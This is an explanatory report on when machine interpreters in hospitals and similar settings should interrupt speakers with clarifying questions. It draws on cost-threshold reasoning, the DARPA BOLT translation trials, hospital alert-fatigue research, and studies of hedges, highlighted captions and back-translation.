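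Quartet combined speech with a camera that estimated whether the user was facing the computer. A similar check would help in a hospital. If the doctor turns to a nurse and mentions another patient's dose, the interpreter has no reason to ask the doctor about the number, even if it heard it badly. Quartet also kept a record of earlier repairs. If a user kept correcting it when its confidence was high, it gave its confidence estimates less weight. An interpreter could do the same after a doctor corrects it twice.

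Paek and Horvitz's system chooses what to ask by calculating the value of information. For each possible question, it works out the best action after every answer it might get, then averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. It compares this average with the value of acting without asking. Suppose the machine has a 40 percent chance of being wrong about the dose and the same chance of being wrong about the word "discharge", and that getting "discharge" wrong would cost 20. Asking about the dose is worth 64, and asking about "discharge" is worth 6.4. Both values exceed the cost of interrupting, but the machine should ask about the dose first. The doctor may well answer by repeating the whole sentence, which could also clear up "discharge".

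Choosing one question at a time like this ignores what might happen several turns later. Checking every possible sequence of questions would take far more computation, and Paek and Horvitz report that the shortcut has worked reasonably well. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes a newer framework that looks further ahead. The system keeps a list of candidate goals with a probability for each, proposes actions, and judges them by their long-term effects before it decides whether to ask again or commit to an answer. An interpreter that planned ahead might hold back a minor question early on if it expected to need the doctor's patience later for a question about the prescription.

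### Waiting for more speech

Simultaneous interpreters can also wait a little longer before they translate. In *Learning When to Commit from Partial Speech for End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Hoang and Axelrod (2026) trained a model to decide when to wait. The model receives English speech in two-second blocks and produces German, Japanese or Chinese text. After each block it either adds to the translation or waits for the next block, and it can't revise earlier output.

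The model compares the probability of the most likely next piece of text with the probability that it should stop there for now. It continues if the first exceeds the second by at least a threshold set by the developer. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.25, the difference is 0.30, so the model would continue with a threshold of 0.2 but wait with a threshold of 0.6. Raising the threshold improves translations but lengthens delays.

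Hoang and Axelrod created training examples without human translations by having the original model translate each complete recording and then successively longer portions of it. Wherever the translation of a portion began with the same words as the full translation, they treated those words as safe to produce at that point. They compared the confidence threshold with two simpler methods, waiting a fixed time at the start and always holding back the last few words. Averaged over a range of delays, their better version scored 66.4 for German translation quality with the confidence threshold, compared with 57.2 for the fixed wait and 59.0 for holding words back. The confidence threshold also did best in Japanese and Chinese.

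Training also made the model better at judging when to continue, cutting its calibration error by 63 to 68 percent. But when Hoang and Axelrod trained it to commit on much weaker evidence, some translations became repetitive or added things the speaker had not said. They tested it on recordings of people reading aloud, so the results may not hold for conversation.

The threshold also doesn't vary with the stakes, so the model needs the same evidence before committing to a dose as to a greeting. A developer could raise the threshold for numbers, but this would help only if later speech were likely to settle the doubt, and the doctor may never mention the number again.

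Waiting can still be a sensible first step. In the dose example with a 5 percent chance of error, asking at once has an expected loss of 4. Suppose the machine waits two seconds and asks only if the doubt remains. If the wait adds a loss of 0.5 and has a 30 percent chance of removing the doubt, the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.3, which is slightly lower. In this example, waiting is better than asking at once if its chance of removing the doubt is above 12.5 percent.

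This calculation assumes that a question is equally disruptive if the machine waits two seconds to ask it. In consecutive mode, waiting may make the question less disruptive, because the doctor will have finished the sentence. In simultaneous mode, it will probably make the question more disruptive, because the doctor will have moved on. If we score the disruption of talking over the doctor at 20 instead of 2, the threshold for asking about a dose rises from 1.25 to 12.5 percent. The machine would then interrupt over a 40 percent doubt but not a 5 percent doubt.

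### What an interruption costs

Of an interruption's drawbacks, lost time is the easiest to estimate. If each question and answer takes ten seconds, six interruptions add a minute to an appointment. The total time lost grows with the number of people who have to wait. A ten-second interruption at a conference with 300 listeners takes 50 minutes of their combined time, which helps explain why interpreters in booths rarely stop a speaker.

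Losing a train of thought can be worse than losing the ten seconds. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports that hospital staff quickly dismiss badly timed computer alerts. One participant described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and getting an alert about the patient's resuscitation status, which was not a priority just then. The alert might have been useful an hour later. To time LookOut's offers of help, Horvitz's group measured how long people looked at an email before turning to their calendar. People took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited longer after those messages. An interpreter can usually interrupt at the end of a turn, but almost never in the middle of bad news.

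Embarrassment is harder to quantify. A patient who has just managed to describe a sexual problem may not want to say it again, and someone with a strong accent may take a request to repeat as criticism. Careful wording can reduce the embarrassment but not remove it, so *c* should be higher for sensitive subjects. *L* may be higher too, since mistranslating an intimate symptom can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

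### When people stop paying attention

Under this rule, the machine asks about the dose when there is a 5 percent chance that it has the dose wrong. Each question is worth asking because a wrong dose is so harmful, but the machine is right in 19 out of 20 such cases, so nearly all of these questions seem like false alarms to the doctor.

Hospitals already have this problem with other machines. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86 to 99.5 percent of alarms from patient monitors were false. Intensive care nurses had to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites a survey in which 93 percent of nurses said alarm fatigue led people to silence or ignore alarms.

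Designers cause some of this by following the same logic as the rule. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation* explains that designers typically make alarms sensitive because they assume a missed emergency costs more than a false alarm. Users then learn to ignore the alarms, so the added sensitivity no longer helps.

Alerts that pop up when doctors prescribe drugs are a closer comparison, because they also interrupt someone and require a decision. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about dangerous drug combinations. Clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of the warnings overall, and between 55.4 and 95.7 percent in individual studies.

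An override can be appropriate, since the doctor may already know about the combination and plan to monitor the patient. The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure alert fatigue. They warn against treating a high override rate as proof of fatigue, because users may be rejecting one badly designed type of alert and still paying attention to the rest.

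Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the cause of alert fatigue by analyzing about 1.3 million reminders, for things like vaccinations and screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. These were sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The typical clinician accepted 19.4 percent of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts. For each additional reminder per appointment, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

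Ancker and colleagues tracked six newly introduced reminders for months and found no steady decline in how often clinicians accepted them. This suggests that people tire of too many alerts at once, and of repeats, more than of alerts themselves. The study compared clinicians with one another and did not vary the number of reminders experimentally, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Clinicians who got more drug alerts were actually more likely to accept reminders.

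An interpreter's question is harder to ignore than a pop-up, because the conversation stops until somebody answers it. But a doctor who is tired of questions can say "yes, yes" without listening, or switch the questions off. Either would reduce *r*, the chance that asking fixes the error.

The cost of a question should therefore include its effect on later ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one needless question makes the next question 30 percent less likely to work, so that *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.56. If the machine later has a 40 percent doubt about a dose, asking is worth 44.8 instead of 64, a loss of 19.2. If such a doubt comes up in one appointment out of ten, the average loss is about 1.9, which nearly doubles the needless question's immediate cost of 2. Counting both raises the threshold for asking about a dose from 1.25 to about 2.4 percent, so the 5 percent doubt about the dose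 would still justify a question.

Two ways of reducing alert fatigue in hospitals also apply to interpreting. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that hospitals commonly try to tailor alerts to severity and to the individual patient. Ancker and colleagues suggest reducing repeated alerts for the same patient. Likewise, an interpreter that has asked how to spell a drug's name should remember the answer for the rest of the conversation.

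### Can a machine know what a mistake would cost?

The machine doesn't need an exact figure for *L*. It has no way to know one, since it can't see what the mother will do with the number or whether the boy is allergic to the drug. With the same *r* and *c* as before, asking is right for any *L* above 6.25 when the doubt is 40 percent, and for any *L* above 50 when it is 5 percent. A developer who is unsure whether a wrong dose should count as 100 or 500 would therefore get the same decision either way. A wrong estimate of *L* can change the decision when asking and not asking are close in expected loss, but if they really are close, choosing the worse one loses little.

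The machine also doesn't need to calculate anything during the conversation. Horvitz points out that designers or users can set thresholds directly, and LookOut let its users do so. Each threshold implies some view about costs. A developer could set one for each type of content and use simple signals to recognize the type, as in this illustrative table, where *r* is again 0.8 and *c* is 2.

| Type of content | Signal | Assumed *L* | Ask if *p* is above |
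|---|---|---|---|
| Dose or drug name | A number next to "milligrams", or a match in a list of drugs | 200 | 1.25% |
| Negation in an instruction | "Not" or "never", or "can" where "can't" is a close second | 100 | 2.5% |
| Consent | "Do you agree", "may we", "sign here" | 100 | 2.5% |
| Appointment time | A number next to a day or "o'clock" | 20 | 12.5% |
| Small talk | None of the above | 3 | 83% |

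Separate thresholds may help even if the costs are equal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a different threshold for each category, which gave better results in classifying aerial or satellite images. An interpreter whose confidence is less reliable for drug names than for everyday words could also benefit from separate thresholds.

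Such signals will sometimes mislead. The number in "I haven't been to Spain for fifteen years" hardly matters, while "comfort measures only" could determine how someone dies, though it has no number, drug name or negation. The signals also depend on an accurate transcript. If the recognizer turns an unfamiliar drug name into two ordinary words, the sentence may look like small talk, so the program should also check the recognizer's other candidate transcriptions. A language model that follows the whole conversation could probably estimate the stakes better than a list of keywords, which could serve as a backup.

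The setting is another signal, and users can supply it with one tap. In a hospital, a developer could raise *L* for everything except obvious pleasantries. In a courtroom, *L* is high because a wrong word can affect a verdict, and *c* is relatively low because interpreters are already expected to ask for clarification under court rules. For two tourists chatting over dinner, the machine could ask only about allergies and prices. At a roadside stop, the machine should check a police officer's request to search a car with particular care, even though it contains no number or drug name, because the officer needs valid consent.

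Choosing *L* and *c* also means deciding whose interests count. The doctor notices every interruption, while the mother and her son suffer if the dose is wrong. The mother will probably never know that these settings exist, and a clinic that chooses them after its doctors complain will tend to set *c* high.

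## What happened when translation systems were built to ask?

A hospital setting thresholds for interrupting would need figures for how often a question fixes an error and how much it slows people down. The best available come from BOLT (Broad Operational Language Technologies), a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Between 2012 and 2015, its teams built translators between English and Iraqi Arabic that could question a speaker before translating. In the early tests, speakers read out sentences designed to cause errors, and the questions fixed many translations. In the last trial, people held whole conversations, and the questions made these longer but no more successful on average.

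### Sentences with planted problems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology planned the first test in its *BOLT Activity B Evaluation Plan* (2012). An operator would read a scripted English sentence to the system, which could ask the operator up to three questions before writing out an Arabic translation. It had to ask them aloud because the operator could not see the screen. No Arabic speaker took part, so the test covered only one side of a conversation.

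The plan lists four teams, from BBN, IBM, the research institute SRI International and the defense contractor SAIC. All four would face the same sentences, on subjects such as food aid, car searches and restaurant opening hours. Most sentences contained a problem known to cause difficulty for translation systems.

| Planted problem | Example from the plan |
|---|---|
| Two words that sound the same | "How much was the weight/wait" |
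| A familiar word in an unfamiliar sense | "We have grave concerns", when the system knows "grave" only as a burial plot |
| A mispronounced word | "exclosives" |
| The wrong word | "People often come here to conjugate" |
| An unfinished sentence | "Did the car in the ..." |
| A word outside the system's vocabulary | A person's name, or an unusual verb |

NIST had to know each system's vocabulary to plant words outside it. It therefore limited the teams' English vocabulary to the data from an earlier DARPA program, plus 69 shared words and up to 50 that each team could choose.

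The operators were native English speakers with military experience. NIST would tell them what each sentence was supposed to mean and instruct them to be "cooperative" but not "enabling", which presumably meant answering questions without doing the system's work for it. Bilingual judges would then count how many of the speaker's ideas appeared in the Arabic version. The plan also called for recording the time and the number of questions, and for favoring systems that needed fewer questions.

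### BBN's first results

BBN tested its own system on similar sentences in 2012. *Active Error Detection and Resolution for Speech-to-Speech Translation*, by Prasad, Kumar and colleagues, describes how it worked. The system recognized and translated a sentence, checked the result for seven types of problem, ranked the suspected problems by severity, and dealt with the most severe one. The speaker could always rephrase the sentence, or say "go ahead" to make the system translate it as it stood.

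The system tried to resolve some uncertainties without asking the speaker. For a word with several senses, it compared the sense used in its translation with the surrounding keywords and with a separate program's prediction. It asked the speaker only if neither matched. In one example, the speaker said "I am looking for the man in charge", and the system offered three meanings of "charge": in command of, payment, or accusation. The speaker chose the first, and the system restricted its translation to that sense.

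The system handled unknown names differently. When the recognizer turned "Sergeant Gonzalez" into "sergeant guns all us", the system played back that part of the recording and asked whether it was a name. If the speaker said yes, it inserted the recording into the Arabic sentence, so the listener heard the name in the speaker's own voice. The same method might work for the brand name of a drug, but it would be useless for a dose, because a mother who speaks only Spanish would not understand a recording of the doctor saying "fifteen".

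English speakers read 103 sentences to the system. BBN counted how often the translation conveyed the problem word or phrase, both in the initial translation and after any questions.

| Planted problem | Sentences | Conveyed before questions | Conveyed after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown word other than a name | 46 | 3 | 20 |
| Word with several senses | 18 | 4 | 10 |
| Words that sound the same | 15 | 4 | 5 |
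| Unknown name | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Mispronunciation | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Unfinished sentence | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Idiom | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 103 | 13 (12.6%) | 48 (46.6%) |

The success rate nearly quadrupled, with an average of 1.4 clarification turns. Of the 90 sentences that failed at first, the questions fixed a net 35, or 39 percent. That figure understates how well the questions worked, because it includes sentences in which the system noticed no problem. In 59 percent of the 103 sentences, the system identified the problem well enough to ask a question that could fix it.

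The differences between types of problem are less certain, because the 103 recordings in *Interactive Error Resolution Strategies for Speech-to-Speech Translation Systems* (Kumar, Roy and colleagues, 2013) came from several people reading only 25 different sentences. The five unfinished sentences, all of which the system rescued, may have been the same sentence read by five people.

Some sentences that the system could translate after rewording had also changed in meaning. One speaker asked, "Are your wages enough to subsist on?" "Subsist" was not in the system's vocabulary, so it asked for a different wording, and the speaker said, "do you make enough money". That is much easier to translate, but the question is no longer whether the person earns enough to live on. The difference might not matter to soldiers handing out aid, but a court interpreter in Washington State could not accept it,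 because the rules there require a witness to repeat exactly the same words.

### One name, two questions

SRI's system went through the official test. In *Can You Give Me Another Word for Hyperbaric?*, Ayan, Mandal and colleagues illustrate the system with the sentence "We need to coordinate the rescue efforts at Hawija Street." The name Hawija was not in the recognizer's vocabulary, so it transcribed "at Hawija Street" as "at all i just street". If the system had translated that, the Arabic would have meant something like "we need to coordinate the rescue efforts only I street".

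Instead, the system marked the garbled words as a probable name. It said it thought it had heard a name, played back the speaker saying "Hawija", and asked if that was right. The speaker said yes and, when asked for the spelling, answered "harry adam william ike jim adam", words whose first letters spell the name. The system converted those letters into Arabic script and put the name back into the original sentence. The translation now referred to rescue efforts at Hawija Street.

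By playing back the recording, the system could indicate a word that it could not write or pronounce. A question such as "What was that after 'efforts at'?" might also have worked, but the speaker would have had to work out which word it meant. With playback, however, one street name took two questions and a spelling. BBN's method needed only one question, but the listener then had to recognize an Arabic name in an American accent.

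SRI's system ended up with the right meaning for the doubtful part in 88 of 121 test sentences. In the other 33, it either noticed no problem or failed to resolve it. Of the 88, it translated 54 correctly, 23 partly correctly and 11 wrongly, so 77 of the 121 sentences, or 64 percent, came out at least partly right. Ayan and colleagues do not report how many sentences the system would have translated correctly without asking questions, so their results don't show how much the questions helped.

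The speaker's answer can correct what the system heard, but the translation can still go wrong afterward, as shown by the 34 sentences that the system understood but did not translate fully correctly. A doctor who has just answered a question about the dose would have good reason to think that the mother now has the right number, even if the dose was mistranslated.

### Putting the answer to use

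A system can also ask a good question, get a good answer and then fail to fit the answer into the sentence. Favre, Rouvier and Bechet studied this step in *Reranked Aligners for Interactive Transcript Correction*, a follow-up to SRI's work. People sometimes supply exactly the missing words, but they also add "I said that", repeat half the sentence, or rephrase it so that the answer no longer fits. Asked about "hyperbaric" in "the hyperbaric chamber", a person might say "the chamber for oxygen therapy".

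The researchers recorded 70 exchanges in which the recognizer had made at least one mistake in the original sentence, and they told the program where the mistake was. Without a question, the transcripts had a word error rate of 30.60 percent. After a question, an answer and SRI's 2013 method of combining the two, the rate was 30.64 percent, so by this measure the speaker's answers did not help.

The method worked when Favre and colleagues gave it accurate transcripts of what people had said, cutting the error rate from 15.14 to 2.27 percent. It failed on real speech because the recognizer made errors in transcribing the answers too, with a word error rate of 14.7 percent, and the program had trouble aligning two faulty transcripts. New methods that also compared words by sound and meaning brought the error rate down to about 21 percent, but the best of them fully corrected only about a quarter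 of the sentences.

These results are compatible with SRI's, because the recordings were deliberately difficult and the error rate covers every word, whereas SRI judged only whether the doubtful part had the right meaning. But they show that an interpreter's question has to be heard over the same noise as the original sentence, since a cart can drown out "one-five" as well as "fifteen".

### The 2015 trial

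By 2015, BBN's system could question both speakers, and its questions were much simpler. It looked only for misrecognized words, played back the most suspect stretch of speech, and asked whether that was a name. The speaker could say "yes", say "go ahead", or rephrase. After three failed attempts in a row, the system stopped asking and translated what it had.

Kumar and colleagues report how it performed in a five-day trial that January. Nine pairs, each with one English speaker and one Iraqi Arabic speaker, sat in separate rooms divided by a soundproof glass wall. Each pair had two sessions of up to two hours, one with the system's questions switched on and one with them off, and the order varied between pairs. Each session offered 16 scenarios of about eight minutes each. In every scenario one speaker had a goal, such as finding out how much damage a natural disaster had done. Topics also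 included military operations, sports, family and pets.

Six judges then rated each conversation from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree) on whether that speaker had achieved the goal and whether the translations were good enough.

| | Questions on | Questions off |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 113 | 125 |
| Average length | 396 seconds | 378 seconds |
| English speaker's turns per conversation | 9.2 | 8.0 |
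| Arabic speaker's turns per conversation | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Goal achieved | 2.27 | 2.40 |
| Translation good enough | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Goal achieved, difficult scenarios | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Goal achieved, easy scenarios | 2.47 | 2.73 |

The system asked 420 questions, or nearly four per conversation, and more than 90 percent of them took only one turn to deal with. Conversations had about 15 percent more turns and lasted 5 percent, or 18 seconds, longer. That is around five seconds per question, which sounds tolerable. The true figure may be higher, because the eight-minute limit would have cut short the slowest conversations, and people may have left things out to save time.

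Taking more turns is not always a bad sign. When the system could not ask questions, the English speakers with the highest recognition error rates took fewer turns. Kumar and colleagues suspect that these speakers covered less material. With only nine pairs, the pattern could easily be due to chance, but it is plausible that people say less to a translator that keeps getting their words wrong.

The goal and quality scores were slightly lower with questions on. Kumar and colleagues give no significance test, and the pairs differed widely, so the trial doesn't show that questions did any harm, only that they brought no large benefit. The judges still tended to agree that the questions had helped, rating that statement 1.70 on the same scale. Judges who see a question lead to a corrected name will naturally call it helpful, but they can't see how the conversation would have gone without it.

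### Why the results differ

BBN's questions did well in 2012 and made no visible difference in 2015, even though the later system recognized speech much better. The errors planted in the 2012 test explain much of the difference. Nearly nine out of ten initial translations in that test failed to convey the problem word, so almost any sentence was worth asking about, and the only downside of questioning every sentence would have been extra turns. In the 2015 conversations, the recognizer got only about 6 percent of words wrong, and most sentences needed no help.

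The detector also missed more than two-thirds of the recognition errors in each language, and many of its alarms were probably false. Most errors therefore reached the listener as they would have with the questions turned off, and speakers spent part of their time confirming words the system had recognized correctly.

People could also fix many problems themselves. In 2012, Prasad and colleagues had already acknowledged that their own test compared the system's questions with no repair at all, although a speaker in a real conversation can ask again after an odd answer. The average goal score with questions off was 2.40 out of 3, which left the system little room for improvement.

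Finally, the 2015 system chose which word to ask about based on its confidence that the word was wrong, regardless of how much the word mattered. It treated a misheard name in a chat about pets the same as one in a medical emergency. The trial is therefore evidence against asking whenever the recognizer seems to have made an error, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that asks only about doses and consent.

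### Does asking help in hard conversations?

Kumar and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the last two rows of the table, that questions help only when the system is struggling with a conversation. With questions on, the goal score was higher in difficult scenarios (2.10 against 2.00) and lower in easy ones (2.47 against 2.73).

This is plausible, since a question is worth more when an error is more likely. But the definition of "difficult" could have produced the same pattern by itself. A scenario counted as difficult if its goal score was below average with questions off. Even if all the scenarios were equally hard and questions made no difference, scores would vary because some pairs get on better than others and some judges are more generous. The scenarios that scored below average with questions off would be the ones that had bad luck. The next time people tried them, their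 luck would be average and their scores would rise, while the scores of the lucky scenarios would fall, an effect called regression to the mean.

The published figures fit this explanation well. The easy scenarios scored 0.73 points higher than the difficult ones with questions off and 0.37 points higher with questions on, as we would expect if about half of the original gap had been luck. The overall average with questions off was 2.40. If luck accounted for half of each group's distance from that average, and the questions had no effect, the difficult scenarios would score about 2.20 on a second try and the easy ones about 2.57. The actual scores were 2.10 and 2.47, each 0.10 lower, so on this reading the questions slightly lowered scores in both groups.

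That reading isn't proven either, because it has two assumptions that can be adjusted to match only two numbers. But if the data fit both a small benefit in hard conversations and a small loss everywhere, they can't show which is correct. It is also unclear how many conversations each average includes. Kumar and colleagues compare 112 conversations in all, but they list 38 difficult ones with questions on and 74 difficult ones with questions off, which leaves none for the easy group. They could have avoided the main problem by using some pairs' scores to decide which scenarios were difficult and comparing only the other pairs' scores.

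They therefore recommend letting users switch questions on when they need them. They note that this works only if users can tell when the system is having difficulty, and the emergency-room doctor could not tell.

### Since the arrival of language models

Since 2024, nobody seems to have published a trial of an interpreter that is built on a language model and asks the speaker questions. In June 2026, Fantinuoli sketched an instruction for such a model, purely as an illustration. It has the interpreter paraphrase cautiously, hedge or leave words out when its confidence falls below a threshold, but doesn't include asking the speaker.

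The closest product on sale, DeepL's Clarify, works with written text. According to heise online's *DeepL*, it asks users about idioms, technical terms and gender-specific references in what they have typed, then uses the answers to improve the translation. Users can take their time answering because nobody is waiting for the next sentence.

Other researchers have looked for ways to get the missing information without interrupting anyone. Yamada (2026), in *Agentic AI Translate*, presents a prototype for written translation that drafts a brief covering the purpose, audience, terminology and any open questions, and translates only after the user approves it. Yamada has not yet tested whether this improves translations. Haznitrama and Oh tested the effect of background information, but they gave it to their systems instead of having the systems ask for it. On difficult lines of dialogue, the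 systems met 36.4 percent of the criteria for a successful translation without context. They met 51.3 percent with a description of the scene, instructions to consider its purpose and tone, and notes on the two cultures. A clinic could likewise enter a patient's medicines before an appointment, so that the interpreter would have fewer drug names to ask about.

A machine interpreter can also use a camera to resolve ambiguity. *Vision-Grounded Machine Interpreting* (2025) describes a working prototype in which a second model describes the scene in front of a camera for the translator. This made the system substantially better at choosing between two meanings of an ambiguous word. If the camera showed a nurse changing a dressing, for instance, the system could translate "discharge" as fluid from a wound rather than release from hospital. The prototype takes separate still pictures, so it misses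 movement, and with several people in view it can connect the words to the wrong person. It also can't get information from the camera that isn't visible, such as the dose a doctor has in mind.

The BOLT results probably understate what a system could do today. More than half of the sentences in BBN's 2012 test contained a word or name outside the recognizer's 38,000-word dictionary. Current recognizers assemble words from smaller pieces, so they can often transcribe names that were not in their training data. A language model could also fit its question to the sentence, instead of asking each time whether a word is a name, and it should be much better at merging an untidy answer into the original sentence. These improvements would not help it decide which uncertainties are worth raising, and the 2015 system's failure to consider this was among its main weaknesses.

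Haznitrama and Oh have built much of what an easy first test of an interpreter that asks questions would need. In some of their longer experiments, language models play two people who share no language and see only the interpreter's translations of each other's messages. Interpreters generally scored about as well in these live conversations as in scripted ones, where the best met 92 to 94 percent of the criteria over six turns. Either simulated speaker could in principle answer a question about what it had just said, but in the published experiments the interpreter only translates and never asks.

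## Could a warning to the listener replace the interruption?

In the 2015 BOLT trial, questions made conversations longer without making them more successful. A machine could instead keep translating and warn people when a translation may be wrong. But a warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In the emergency room, neither the doctor nor the mother can check the translated dose alone, because the doctor doesn't know what the mother heard and she doesn't know what the doctor said.

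| Option | Who can act on it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken hedge or warning | The mother | To realize that the doubt is the interpreter's, and to be willing to ask the doctor |
| Highlighted word in the Spanish caption | The mother | Another source for the number, such as a label |
| Transcript of the English | The doctor | A view of the screen and time to read it |
| Translation back into English | The doctor | The same, or an earpiece |
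| Later correction | The mother | To know which number it replaces |
| Transfer to a human | The human interpreter | The doubtful sentence and what came before it |

### What listeners notice without help

Listeners who don't know the speaker's language notice very few translation errors on their own. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., short Spanish messages with English translations, and asked which of two pictures each message described. In one message, the writer described stepping on letters and signs in many languages, so the correct picture was a decorated floor. The faulty translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested the other picture, a wall of sticky notes.

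The 36 visitors who knew Spanish well recognized errors of every kind. The 63 who knew none did not rate faulty translations significantly lower than correct ones, even when the English was clumsy. Visitors who lost points because of an error tried harder to compare the two texts, but this didn't help those with little or no Spanish. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know the language relied on bad translations mostly because they didn't know what else to do, not because they were confident in them. A warning could therefore alert the mother to a problem she would never discover alone, but it would also have to include instructions for what to do next.

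### Hedges and other spoken signals

A spoken hedge may be too subtle to work as a warning. In *From Delays to Densities* (2024), the vaguest wording lowered people's trust in written forecasts, but vagueness didn't significantly affect their trust in spoken ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research in which words like "possibly" did lower trust, while confident wording raised it even for wrong answers. Neither paper studies interpreting, where the listener also has to work out whether the speaker or the interpreter is unsure.

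The machine could signal uncertainty by changing how it speaks, without adding words. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024), 48 people read sentences aloud, listened to a speech recognizer's transcription of them, and judged whether it was right. They judged 85 percent correctly when the system slowed down only for results it was unsure of, compared with 80 percent at normal speed, 79 percent when a beep marked the uncertain results, and 76 percent when everything was slow. Only the difference between 85 and 76 percent was statistically significant.

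These listeners knew what the sentence should have been but located only 49 percent of the errors. The mother has nothing to compare the number with. If she hears a slow *cincuenta*, she may think the machine is stressing the dose because it is important.

### Highlighted words

A highlight on a caption takes no speaking time, but it depends on a detector that is often wrong. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested the confidence scores of nine speech recognizers. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, only 41 to 55 percent of flagged words were wrong, depending on the recognizer, and the flags caught 36 to 64 percent of the errors.

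Kuhn and colleagues then asked 36 native German speakers to correct German transcripts while the recording played once. They cut the error rate by 47 percent without highlights, by 48 percent with about 4 percent of the words highlighted, and by 45 percent with 13 to 21 percent highlighted. These differences were not significant. In the version with fewer highlights, people were more likely to fix an error if it was highlighted, so they may have overlooked errors that were not.

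The mother would be worse off than these participants, who could understand the original speech. A caption reading "15?" shows her which word to doubt, and she might check it against the label on the bottle. If the label gives no dose for a child, she still has to ask the doctor.

### Learning where the machine goes wrong

Transcripts and highlights might also help over time by teaching people what kinds of mistakes a system makes. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland tested this with a game in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. Forty-five people worked through 16 passages of French speech, each with a machine translation into English. A language model then answered a multiple-choice question using only the English text.

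Before answering, players could send any sentence to a "professional", who replaced it with a correct translation. Each sentence they sent reduced the reward. For a four-sentence passage, a right answer earned 12 points if the player had sent no sentences, 9 for one, 6 for two, and 0 for all four. A wrong answer lost 6 points. The best strategy was to send only sentences whose errors would change the answer, and an interpreter deciding when to ask faces much the same problem.

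Fifteen players had no help, 15 saw the machine's transcript of the French, and 15 saw likely errors highlighted in the English. The table shows their average final scores and the share of questions the language model got right.

| | Little French | Intermediate | Fluent | All players | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68.0% |
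| Highlighted errors | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts help people learn a system's weaknesses by showing its speech recognition errors. But the whole gain came from players with intermediate French, whose scores nearly doubled. Players at the other two levels scored lower with transcripts than without. Han and colleagues suggest that fluent players may have read the transcript instead of listening carefully. Each figure for a language level comes from only four to seven people, so one or two good players could account for some of the differences.

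Players who saw highlights got the most answers right but had the lowest scores. They often sent any highlighted sentence to the professional, which fixed the errors but used up the reward. They relied on the highlights without learning to judge the translations. A live interpreter could not provide highlights this good, because the program that made them had a correct English text to compare with.

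Fluent and intermediate players made better choices as the game went on, but players with little French did not improve and tended to send extra sentences to avoid the penalty. Players most easily learned to spot errors involving noisy or similar-sounding speech and incomplete or unnatural English. As systems improve, their output will sound more natural, so unnatural English will become a less useful clue. A mother who knows no English is in a weaker position than any of these groups, and she could not understand an English transcript.

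The doctor could read it, though, and would know at once that "fifty" was wrong. But even a correct transcript doesn't guarantee correct Spanish.

### Translating back for the speaker

A back-translation turns the Spanish output into English again, so the doctor can compare what the mother is getting with what the doctor meant to say. This can expose the misheard dose.

The early evidence was discouraging. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to use a translation tool to write requests for online forms in Czech or Estonian. Seeing a back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve the translations they submitted. Highlighting suspect words didn't help either. The highlighter relied mainly on the translation system's own word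 probabilities, which Zouhar and colleagues say may not reveal mistranslated numbers or names.

Participants who suspected an error could only reword the English and hope the translation improved. The Czech translation of "I teach my son English" used the word for an Englishman, and adding "language" to the English fixed it. But changing "has expired" to "is out of date" in a question about an identity card made the Czech worse.

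Doctors who could reject a translation outright benefited more from the method. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 65 physicians 28 sentences from emergency-room discharge instructions, with Chinese translations that none of them could read. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either a back-translation or a quality estimate, which was a short statement of how much of the meaning had survived.

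Quality estimates improved the physicians' overall score, which rewarded correct decisions and penalized confident mistakes. Back-translations did not improve it, partly because physicians who saw them did worse on the good translations. A back-translation can introduce errors that make a good translation look bad.

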